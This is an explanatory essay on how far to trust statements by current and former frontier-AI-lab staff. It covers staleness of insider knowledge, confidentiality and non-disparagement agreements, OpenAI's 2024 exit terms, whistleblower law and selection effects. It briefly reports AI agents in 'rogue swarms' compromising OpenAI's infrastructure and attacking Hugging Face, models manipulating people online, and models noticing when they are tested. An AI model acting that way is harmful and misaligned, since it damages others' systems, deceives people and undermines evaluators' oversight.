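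Staff turnover is easier to measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said in August 2024 that about 16 of roughly 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He described steady departures during that year. If these departures took place over eight months, people left at a continuous rate of about 0.9 a year, which would leave only 9% of the original group after 2.5 years. But the departures followed the board's firing and rehiring of Sam Altman in November 2023, so this rate is probably too high for an ordinary year.

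The model's main weakness is that it assumes a constant rate of change, when companies often change in bursts after a crisis or a reorganisation. A reader who knows that a lab reorganised its safety teams last spring should use that fact instead of the average rate.

### Current and former employees' reviews

Some evidence from ordinary companies suggests that people who have left know less about the present. *Crowdsourced employer reviews and stock returns* (Green, Huang and colleagues, 2019) used about a million Glassdoor reviews from 2008 to 2016, and its main analysis covered 1,238 listed companies. Companies were ranked every quarter by how much their average employee rating had changed. Over the next three months, shares in the fifth of companies with the biggest improvements outperformed shares in the fifth with the biggest declines by 0.74% a month when larger companies counted for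 more, and by 0.84% when all companies counted equally.

The researchers then repeated the exercise separately for current and former employees. With all companies counted equally, and after adjusting for standard influences on share prices, the gap was 0.88% a month using current employees' reviews, but only 0.28% using former employees' reviews, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They reasoned that current employees are more likely to see relevant information while it is fresh.

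The contrast is weaker than it looks, because two results can differ in significance without differing significantly from each other. The published figures imply standard errors of about 0.30 and 0.45 percentage points. If the two estimates were independent, the difference of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.54, so chance could easily produce it. The version that gives larger companies more weight shows a difference in the same direction (0.52% against −0.24%), but it isn't conclusive either. Former employees may also write noisier reviews for reasons other than outdated knowledge, such as anger about how they left. Not every analysis of Glassdoor ratings has found that improving companies outperform.

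The advantage was also brief. A typical improvement in ratings predicted extra returns of about 0.25% a month during the next quarter. In the three quarters after that, it predicted between 0.03% and 0.10% a month, and none of these later results was statistically significant. Green and colleagues had expected this, since investors gradually learn what only insiders knew at first. Inside knowledge can therefore lose its value by becoming wrong or by becoming public while still right. For example, Coxon's remark that models know when someone is testing them was accurate, but Anthropic had already published it. The decay model covers only knowledge that becomes wrong.

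The study applies only loosely to AI labs, for the same reasons as Huang and colleagues' study of employees' business outlooks. Its finding gives readers some reason to prefer a recent leaver's account of how a lab is doing now, but they can't use it to set a value for $\lambda$.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's knowledge of OpenAI

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, where part of his job was to forecast AI progress. He quit in April 2024, prepared to give up his equity to be free to criticise the company. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. When he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, his first-hand knowledge of OpenAI was almost two and a half years old.

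In a June 2024 New York Times story, carried by the NZ Herald, he said that he told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. He also said that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, including a joint board with Microsoft that was supposed to review new models before release. His account of the conversation is as good evidence now as it was then, because it describes a single event. His observation about the procedures was first-hand too, but it describes how OpenAI worked when GPT-4 was its best model. At the fast rate in the table, there is about a 17% chance that the same procedures were still in place when he spoke to the Senate.

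Some of what Kokotajlo knew about OpenAI went out of date soon after he left in April 2024. In May, the company dissolved Superalignment, the team that Jan Leike had led. In October, it disbanded the AGI Readiness team, through which Miles Brundage had advised the company, and reassigned its members, according to a CNBC report on NBC DFW. An accurate description of OpenAI's safety teams from April was therefore wrong within weeks, and even less accurate by the end of the year. These changes don't settle whether safety work got worse, since Kokotajlo told Sharon Goldman that some of the Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

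Testimony can also go out of date partly because the lab responds to it. Kokotajlo refused to sign exit papers that barred departing employees from criticising OpenAI. After Vox reported on those terms in May 2024, the company said it would remove them from its standard paperwork. Someone who repeated his account a year later as a description of current practice would have ignored that statement.

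One of Kokotajlo's older claims, however, has since gained support. In 2024 he said he had been told that Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. His account was second-hand, and Microsoft denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, later reported that after an investigation by the New Yorker, Microsoft confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If that report is right, Microsoft's denial was false and an important part of what Kokotajlo had heard was true. But the confirmation doesn't by itself show that the tests lacked the board's approval.

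### What Kokotajlo told the Senate in 2026

Very little of the short speech that Kokotajlo (2026) published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* depended on his time at OpenAI. He gave his old job and his reasons for resigning, which are first-hand. Most of what he said about the present came from elsewhere:

- He described the Hugging Face attack, which happened more than two years after he left and which OpenAI and outside examiners had documented. He relied on OpenAI's disclosure again before the New York City Council in October, as Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reported.
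- On how far staff now depend on AI, he quoted a public statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam is the witness for that.
- For his claim that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of their computing power on AI research and development, he cited "recent estimates".
- He said that there had been several "rogue swarms" of agents, and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure. He named no source for this in the speech, so a listener would want to know whether he had read it in a published report or heard it from someone.

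The testimony may still be right. Kokotajlo has spent years studying these companies, and he probably reads their reports more critically than most people do. But when he describes the labs as they are now, he is an informed analyst, and readers can consult his sources directly. Introducing him as a former OpenAI researcher could lead listeners to think he watched the events of 2026 from inside.

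His forecasts should be dated separately because he has revised them. In 2024 he gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2027, but by November 2025 his median had moved into the 2030s. In the Senate he gave a 50% chance that AI companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). AGI and automated AI research are different milestones, so the first two forecasts can't be compared exactly with the last two. Still, he made all of these revisions after leaving OpenAI, so what he learned there can't explain them. A listener who wants his view should use his latest forecast and weigh it by his reasoning and track record.

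### Friends who still work there

People who leave a lab can keep learning about it from friends who stay. Kokotajlo told Sharon Goldman in August 2024 that he still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI. Such contacts can keep a former employee much better informed than the average outsider.

Even recent information from friends is second-hand, however. For example, Kokotajlo could have known from his own work who made up the original 30 staff, but he had left four months before he said that 16 remained. That number was fairly easy to check, because Sharon Goldman's article named ten of the people who had left. Their motives were harder to check. Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak to the reasons for all of the resignations and only suspected that they matched his own.

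Former employees' friends also leave the lab. If they left at the 2024 rate of 0.9 departures per remaining colleague per year, someone with ten friends inside would have about one after 2.5 years. Those who remain may become more careful about what they say. After OpenAI fired them in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

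A former employee can make a secondhand claim far more useful by saying "a colleague on that team told me in August" instead of "OpenAI does this". Readers can then date the claim to when the colleague saw the practice, and allow for one more person who might have misunderstood it.

### Memory of past events

People's memories of dated events change, and knowing how things turned out can distort what they remember having thought. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested this in a 1975 study. Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, they asked students to estimate the probability of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their estimates. About two weeks after a visit, 67% of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. Among those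 asked several months later, the figure was 84%.

Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is modest but consistent. The bias mostly casts doubt on claims of the form "I could see this coming". Kokotajlo told Sharon Goldman that his worries about OpenAI's culture, and his first thoughts of leaving, came before the board crisis of November 2023. He may well be right, but he said so nine months after the crisis. His resignation email of April 2024 is better evidence of what he thought that month, because he wrote it at the time. Company staff have the same problem, since anyone at OpenAI who now recalls how worrying the June 2026 alert seemed also knows that the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

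A former employee's earliest statement may not be the best one. Joseph Zarandona and Michael Camuso (1985) compared the reasons employees gave in exit interviews with the reasons the same people gave 18 months later. The share who blamed pay and benefits fell from 38% to 12%, while the share who blamed their supervisors rose from 4% to 24%. Some may have become more candid once they no longer needed a reference, and others may have revised their memories. The comparison can't separate these explanations. It also concerns motives for leaving, which are easier to reinterpret than whether a test took place.

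A reader who has an early and a late statement from the same person should compare them. Kokotajlo wrote in a 2024 email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". In 2026 he gave the Senate the same reason and added a second, that he had wanted to speak more freely about the industry. The first reason was recorded in the month he left. The second may be just as true, but the email quoted in 2024 doesn't confirm it.

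## Reading statements that confidentiality has made vague

A former employee who worked on the system in question and left last month may still write a statement from which readers learn almost nothing. The employee may have had nothing to tell, or may have left out details because of a contract, a law or the prospect of losing a lot of money. The reader's next step is to find out what the employee was not free to say.

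### What each restriction removes

An engineer might want to post this: "Our model failed 12 of its 40 safety tests in March, because of our new training method. A company lawyer warned managers about the results. They released the model anyway, which was reckless." Different restrictions would remove different parts.

- A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information. Lab staff normally sign one when they join, and it continues after they leave. It would remove the test results, their cause and the lawyer's warning. The engineer could still call the release reckless, but without giving the reasons.
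- A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising a company, even with true or public facts. It would remove the word "reckless" and probably the failed tests too, even if a newspaper had already printed the results.
- Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It applies even to people who never signed anything. It covers the training method much more clearly than the number of failed tests.
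- Legal privilege protects confidential conversations in which a client seeks a lawyer's advice. In the United States, the privilege over advice to a company belongs to the company, so a former employee can't waive it. The engineer could not repeat the lawyer's warning. But the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that privilege covers the conversation and not the underlying facts, so it wouldn't prevent her from saying that the model failed.
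- Equity that a company can withhold doesn't forbid anything, but it makes speaking expensive. Lab staff get much of their pay as shares that "vest", or become theirs, after a set time. At a private company they can usually sell those shares only when the company arranges a sale. An engineer who might lose millions could drop the whole post, although the law allowed parts of it.

Someone subject to all five might post only "I left because I disagreed with some decisions," and someone who had quarrelled with a manager about working hours might post the same sentence.

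Lifting one restriction leaves the others in place. Jacob Coxon told Axios he had no vested Anthropic shares to protect, but his posts still contained few first-hand facts. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR argued in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post, that confidentiality agreements already cover criticism based on what someone saw inside a lab, so a non-disparagement clause only matters for criticism based on public information. When a lab releases people from such a clause, readers should expect more opinions but not many more facts.

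### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, according to the passage of Piper's story that Willison reproduced. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

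Sam Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said its exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling vested equity, but that he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May Vox published company documents that gave much more detail:

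- A letter that Kwon had signed told leavers that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity.
- In two cases, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign. When one person asked for another week, a representative refused. Another person, who asked for two more weeks, got a warning that not signing "could impact your equity".
- One former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI then sent papers that threatened to exclude this person from future share sales, instead of threatening to cancel the shares.
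- The incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity let it reduce a dismissed employee's holding to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". They dated from April 2023, and Business Insider also reported that Altman had signed them.

The documents show beyond reasonable doubt that OpenAI made the threat and that its staff were still using it that spring. They also show that Altman had the chance to know about it, but they are weaker evidence against his claim that he didn't, because chief executives sign long legal papers that they haven't read closely. Nothing in the documents contradicts his statement that the company never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out.

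OpenAI wrote to former staff on 23 May that it would not cancel their vested equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from their non-disparagement clauses, except where the agreement was mutual and the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI also said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers.

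The release was less clear than the headlines suggested. Former employees who commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had received different emails. OpenAI told some that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, but cancelled only particular clauses for others. One person, who had worked there in 2017, got an email that let them criticize the company but still not mention the restriction, and stayed quiet until the company gave explicit permission. The commenter from METR noted that the original contract required both sides to sign any change, so it was unclear whether an informal email was legally binding.

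### Reading silence

The agreement's secrecy clause also misled people who never heard from former employees. Suppose someone who knew of a serious problem at a lab would speak up 30% of the time if free to do so, but only 3% of the time under a secret lifelong ban, and that nobody invents problems. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 0.70 for a person who is free to speak and 0.97 for a person under the ban. If five people who would have known are all silent, and each decided separately, a reader who began with a 50% estimate that the problem existed should drop to about 14% if the five were free to speak, but only to 46% if they were under the ban. Before May 2024, outsiders who were reassured by the silence of former OpenAI staff were in effect using the calculation for people free to speak, when they should have used the one for people under a ban.

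*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a partial remedy, named after the "warrant canaries" that some companies post to state that they have never received a secret government demand for customer data. If a company receives one, it takes the notice down, and customers can infer why. Similarly, former OpenAI staff who were free to criticise the company could say so publicly, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. The post estimated that over 500 people might have signed the non-disparagement agreement. Only five had publicly reported being released from it.

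Outsiders often guess wrongly about who is bound by an agreement. The post highlighted several former employees who had gone on to work in AI policy or safety testing, but its writers later removed three who said they had never signed and a fourth whom OpenAI had released. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the writers had also interpreted one of the contract's clauses too broadly. It's better to ask people directly what they signed, although someone under a secret agreement may not be able to answer.

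### The Right to Warn letter and what has changed since

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's message to its former staff, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic. Seven gave their names, but all four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

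The letter argued that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. It asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
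3. They would let staff raise concerns publicly too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The letter didn't describe a specific danger that a company had concealed, so it is only weak evidence that one existed. It is much better evidence about the restrictions, because the signatories knew first-hand what they had signed and the Vox documents corroborated the part about OpenAI.

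Companies have since gone furthest on the first principle. Besides OpenAI's changes, Anthropic said in 2024 that it was removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, covers part of the second principle by requiring large developers to give some staff an anonymous internal channel. The last two principles remain in dispute. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for mishandling sensitive information. They told NPR that the company had punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers.

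### What the law protects now

The United States has no single federal law that protects whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger protection, explain that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them. Private-sector employees mostly depend on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Securities and Exchange Commission forbids agreements that stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law.

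Many AI risks aren't illegal, which leaves a gap in legal protection for employees who report them. Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body that the model was dangerous. They think it's unclear whether any current law would have protected that person.

SB 53 goes further, but only for employees whose job involves managing serious safety risks. They can report a danger from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They can also report breaches of SB 53 itself. The protection covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not posts or interviews.

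Congress has considered broader rules. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI workers. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that September.

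These laws mostly make it safer to tell an official than to tell the public. Someone may therefore post a vague resignation letter and send a regulator a detailed complaint in the same week, and readers of the letter would have no way to know about the complaint.

### How far "I cannot say more" should move a reader

Almost everyone who has worked at a frontier lab could truthfully say "I cannot say more", whether they know a grave secret or only routine ones, such as an upcoming product launch.

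Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab is hiding a serious safety problem that this speaker would know about. If there is one, the reader expects a departing employee to hint at it in this way 40% of the time. If there isn't, the reader still expects such a hint 30% of the time, for these reasons:

- 12 percentage points come from people who are vague about everything.
- 8 points come from people who use confidentiality as an excuse when nothing stops them from speaking.
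- 10 points come from people who really are bound, but about something ordinary.

The likelihood ratio is 40/30, or about 1.3, and the probability rises only from 20% to 25%.

If the reader then learns that a contract does cover the subject, and that the speaker has given dates, names and reasons wherever they were free to, the excuse part drops to zero and the part for habitual vagueness might drop to 2 points. The 40% stays the same, so the ratio becomes 40/12, or about 3.3, and the probability rises to 45%. Outsiders will find it hard to remove the last 10 points, because labs treat nearly all their internal work as confidential.

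A specific claim is much more useful than a vague one, even when the speaker withholds how they know it. In the summer of 2024, a commenter on LessWrong wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. The commenter cited private information they couldn't share, so readers couldn't inspect the evidence, but the claim was specific enough for Anthropic to confirm or deny. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, though it had never tied them to vested equity, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

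### Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig

Two researchers left rival labs on Monday 9 February 2026 and explained themselves in very different ways.

Mrinank Sharma had worked on AI safety at Anthropic for two years. In his resignation letter, which he republished as *Why I Left Anthropic* (2026), he wrote "The world is in peril" and attributed this to a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In a footnote, he said that he had covered this in two internal documents, *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability* and *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds*, but that confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them.

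Readers filled in the missing details themselves. Anthropic published a safety update and a new risk report soon afterwards, and South First described how people linked the two events in one story, although nobody had shown that one caused the other. Gizmodo instead called the threat in the letter vague and mostly undefined.

Sharma was almost certainly bound by confidentiality, since companies rarely let people take internal documents with them. But he was specific mainly about his achievements, such as defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He gave no example of the pressures he mentioned, not even a public one, such as a published commitment that Anthropic had struggled to keep. He also wrote that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and throughout society, which makes his letter less of an accusation against one company. The letter therefore belongs much nearer the 25% in the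 example above than the 45%.

The document titles are the most useful part. An employee who writes a proposal to strengthen accountability presumably thinks there is too little of it, which is mild evidence of a problem. But Sharma also said he was proud of his recent work on "internal transparency mechanisms", so Anthropic had apparently let him pursue some of these ideas.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and published an essay in the New York Times two days later, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported that she had spent two years helping to guide safety policies and shape how OpenAI built and priced its models. She named the decision she objected to and explained why.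 People had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she argued that using this archive to sell advertising risked manipulating them, though she didn't think advertising was wrong in itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* described her main message as distrust.

Hitzig could be specific because OpenAI had announced the ads. A reader could confirm that they existed, compare them with the company's promises, and check a year later whether her fears had come true. Her claim is therefore easier to test than Sharma's, though not necessarily right. News reports of her essay don't mention any internal discussion about the ads. Her work on pricing gave her a better basis than most people for predicting how OpenAI would respond to the need for revenue, but an outsider could have made the same argument.

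Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August and backed Coxon's account shortly afterward, took a similar approach in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He linked to published reports on the Hugging Face attack and on Anthropic models that had manipulated people online. Readers could check both without trusting him, but they could not do the same for his view that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. An insider's details about near misses would be very valuable here, but they are the kind of thing a non-disclosure agreement would cover.

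### Ways to recover the missing content

An interviewer can often learn more by asking about public facts. Sharma might not be able to describe an internal document, but he could perhaps say which of Anthropic's published commitments he had in mind when he wrote about pressure. A former employee could also read a lab's safety report and say whether they would have signed it. That answer would still be an opinion, but about a text anyone can examine.

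A reporter who already has a specific claim from someone else can ask a former employee for a yes or no. The former employee then doesn't have to supply details, although even a "yes" may break a non-disclosure agreement. A refusal to answer shows something only if the person would have denied a false claim. If they refuse all such questions on principle, their refusal isn't evidence either way. The question also needs to be narrow. "Did the team skip the biology test before the March release?" leaves much less room for misunderstanding than "Were there safety problems?"

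Former employees can share some information only with an official, at least at first. A protected disclosure lets an authority ask for documents and question other staff, and a court or legislature may be able to compel testimony despite a private contract. The public may have to wait months for the result. Someone with access can also review the material and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets, as METR did with evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public. For Sharma's letter, that reviewer would need to read only two documents, whose titles are already public.

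The METR commenter on LessWrong also favoured an idea from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A lab would choose some of its public statements and let employees anonymously attach caveats or contradictions, which readers would see next to the original. A promise to stop training at a certain level of danger would be a good candidate. Employees could share information without resigning, but they would have to trust that the lab couldn't identify them, and readers would have to allow for objections from people who were mistaken or had a grudge.

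### When confidentiality is an excuse

Sceptics can reply that this is too generous. Hinting at terrible secrets is easy and brings attention, and nobody can refute a hint. Days after the Right to Warn letter, Platformer ran an article headlined *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The question was reasonable, since the letter gave no examples.

A reader can partly test whether confidentiality explains a vague statement. If a non-disparagement clause was the obstacle, the speaker should become more critical once the company lifts it. If a non-disclosure agreement is the obstacle, the speaker should still be able to discuss public facts in detail. People who want to speak usually try to get permission, as the OpenAI employee from 2017 did by writing to the human resources department. Someone who stays equally vague after the restriction ends, and has never tried any other way to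 speak, probably has less to tell than they suggested.

But people can sincerely feel bound by an agreement that is legally weak, so a lawyer's opinion that someone is free to speak doesn't show that their caution is feigned. The METR commenter had been advised that OpenAI's old agreement was probably unenforceable, and said that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They still thought that having signed had some effect, because they wanted a reputation for keeping their word so that labs would trust them with confidential information. They also mentioned informal pressure, such as labs becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's colleagues.

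Companies also cite confidentiality as a reason for not answering. OpenAI said it dismissed three researchers for mishandling "sensitive information", a claim that is hard for outsiders to assess without knowing what the information was. A company may have good reasons to withhold such details, including the privacy of other staff and a possible lawsuit. But it can usually choose to release its own secrets, or let an independent reviewer see them, whereas a former employee needs the company's permission. Unexplained vagueness should therefore count somewhat more against a company than against a former employee.

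## Who speaks, who stays silent, and why

The public hears even clear, recent, first-hand testimony only from people who chose to speak, and those people are unrepresentative of everyone who could have. Readers should correct for this selection effect before they ask about anyone's motives, because it can mislead them even when every speaker is honest and well informed.

### From a lab's staff to the news

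Selection begins with who chooses to join a lab. Some people take a job at one because they already fear what it is building. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Goertzel (2026) writes in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that it has long encouraged ambitious young people to join labs and change them from within. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had all worked on AI safety or policy before OpenAI last hired them. But people who think nobody should build such systems mostly don't apply, so it is hard to say whether lab staff start out more worried than other AI researchers.

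The people who leave an AI lab are not a random sample of its staff, and neither are those who speak publicly after leaving. Someone who quits for a better salary has little reason to write about it, and contracts keep some of the others quiet.

The media choose among those who do speak. Jacob Coxon's resignation took him from obscurity to fame "literally overnight", as Gizmodo put it, but an engineer who left the same week thinking things were going fine would probably not have made the news. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) writes that people had been giving warnings for years and few outsiders noticed. In Lambert's view, news of Coxon's resignation spread because "fear sells" and because the events of 2026 had made the public readier to listen.

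The effects of these filters multiply. Suppose that 10% of a lab's staff are seriously alarmed, and that compared with their colleagues they are three times as likely to leave, ten times as likely to speak publicly once they have left, and five times as likely to get coverage when they speak. An alarmed employee is then 150 times as likely to end up in the news, and about 94% of the former employees the public hears from will be alarmed, compared with 10% of the staff.

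The filters distort opinions much more than particular facts. If a former employee says that staff skipped a test, the silence of contented colleagues doesn't make the claim less likely to be true, unless some of them were there and would have objected.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of how people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining or arguing (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more likely to try voice first. The possibility of exit can make voice more effective, because managers listen more carefully to someone they might lose.

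Resignations can also leave an organisation with fewer people who would push it to improve, because, as Hirschman noticed, those who care most about quality are often the first to go. If that happens at a lab, the remaining staff will sound more content after each wave of resignations, even if nothing has improved.

Hirschman also discussed problems that people can't escape by leaving. A parent who moves a child out of a bad public school still has to live in a community with badly educated people. In such cases, he argued, the real choice is often between voice from inside and voice from outside. This fits the labs well, since someone who thinks AI could kill everyone is no safer after resigning. It helps explain why some people speak out when they leave, when someone who merely disliked the job would have left quietly.

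Staying at a lab doesn't show that an employee is content either. Hirschman described how critics of the Vietnam War inside the US government persuaded themselves that they could do more good by staying, while their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters whose objections they could predict and ignore. A worried safety researcher might stay at a lab for the same reason, rightly or wrongly.

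A reader can ask what a former employee tried before leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo says he urged Sam Altman to change course, and Mrinank Sharma wrote two internal proposals. Raising a concern internally is some evidence that it was real, and may have left emails or memos behind. But someone who didn't try may also have had a real concern and kept quiet after watching others try and fail.

### What the number of critics can show

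Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that 3,000 people could speak publicly about a lab. If the lab has a serious problem, each has a 0.2% chance of doing so. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.05% rather than zero, because a few people will always be mistaken, angry or opposed to the whole enterprise.

The expected number of critics is then 6 if there is a serious problem and 1.5 if there isn't. If everyone decides independently, the number who speak closely follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. With $\mu$ as the expected number,

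$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ critics}) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^{j}}{j!}$$

The last column of the table shows what happens to a reader who began with a 20% estimate that the problem exists.

| What the reader learns | Probability if there is a problem | Probability if there isn't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one critic | 99.8% | 77.7% | 1.3 | 24% |
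| At least three critics | 93.8% | 19.1% | 4.9 | 55% |
| At least six critics | 55.4% | 0.45% | 124 | 97% |

So the bare existence of a critic shows very little about a large company. With 3,000 possible speakers, there would probably be at least one either way. (The critic may still have reported a fact that deserves much more weight, but that weight comes from the fact and from how the critic knows it.)

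Calculating the probability of "at least" one critic is right for someone who hasn't counted all the critics. If a reader knows that exactly one person out of the 3,000 has spoken, the likelihood ratio is only about 0.04. This is strong evidence against a problem, because the model predicts six critics if a problem exists. But suppose contracts make everyone ten times less likely to speak, whether or not there is a problem. The expected number of critics falls to 0.6 with a problem and 0.15 without one, and the ratio for exactly one critic rises to about 2.6. Whether a lone critic is evidence for or against a problem therefore depends on how free everyone else was to speak.

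The ratio of 124 also holds only if the six critics decided independently, but former lab employees often know one another. In an extreme case, the 3,000 people form 500 groups of six friends, and each group speaks together or not at all. At the same rates, the chance that at least one group speaks is 63% if there is a problem and 22% if there isn't. Testimony from six critics then has a likelihood ratio of only 2.9, which raises the reader's estimate from 20% to 42%.

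A campaign can have a similar effect. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an advocacy group would find six critics to speak whether or not the lab had a serious problem, and that otherwise people decide independently. The likelihood ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.554}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.0045} \approx 11$$

If the chance of coordination is 20%, the ratio is about 3. Six independent critics would be so unlikely at a lab without a problem that even a small chance of coordination removes most of the evidential weight of their number. But the calculation would discount their testimony too much if the group organised because its members had seen a problem.

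Readers can judge how independent some critics are by checking whether they worked on different teams, left at different times and offer different facts. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had started a research paper together about monitoring how AI models reason, according to the letter they wrote after OpenAI fired them. Their shared view that safety work needs outside partners is therefore worth little more than one person's. But each also describes different events that led to the dismissals, so the letter contains three accounts on that subject.

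Raw counts pose the same problem in official complaint systems. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received roughly 25,000 whistleblower tips in its 2024 fiscal year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

### Motives on both sides

After allowing for selection, a reader can ask what each speaker stands to gain. A motive matters because it changes how likely someone would be to make a claim if it were false. If people would say the same thing whatever they had seen, their saying it is almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio near 1), even if they are sincere.

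Financial incentives mostly encourage silence. Former employees who still own shares lose money if their testimony lowers the company's value, and current executives usually have much more to lose. Owning shares therefore makes someone's criticism of the company more credible and their reassurance less so. The reverse can apply when someone owns shares in a competitor.

Career interests can make testimony more or less critical. Someone who hopes to work at another lab has a reason to keep their criticism mild. Someone who has joined a rival may benefit from making their old employer look bad, and someone who now works in advocacy needs the danger to seem important. A company's spokesperson has the most obvious career motive, since their job is to defend the company.

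People who left on bad terms also want to justify themselves. Korbak, Wang and Balesni have an interest in showing that OpenAI fired them for ordinary safety work, and OpenAI has an equal interest in showing that it had good grounds.

Prior beliefs are harder to notice than financial interests because no money changes hands. Suppose that someone who was already sure AI would be disastrous has a 2% chance of resigning with a public warning if a lab is reckless and a 1.5% chance if it is careful. Their warning is then only about 1.3 times as likely if the lab is reckless. For someone who arrived unconcerned, the chances might be 0.4% and 0.05%, which makes a warning 8 times as likely if the lab is reckless. The second person's warning is therefore stronger evidence about the lab, though the first may be right about AI. Similarly, a former employee's report that all is well is weaker evidence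 if they were already a committed optimist.

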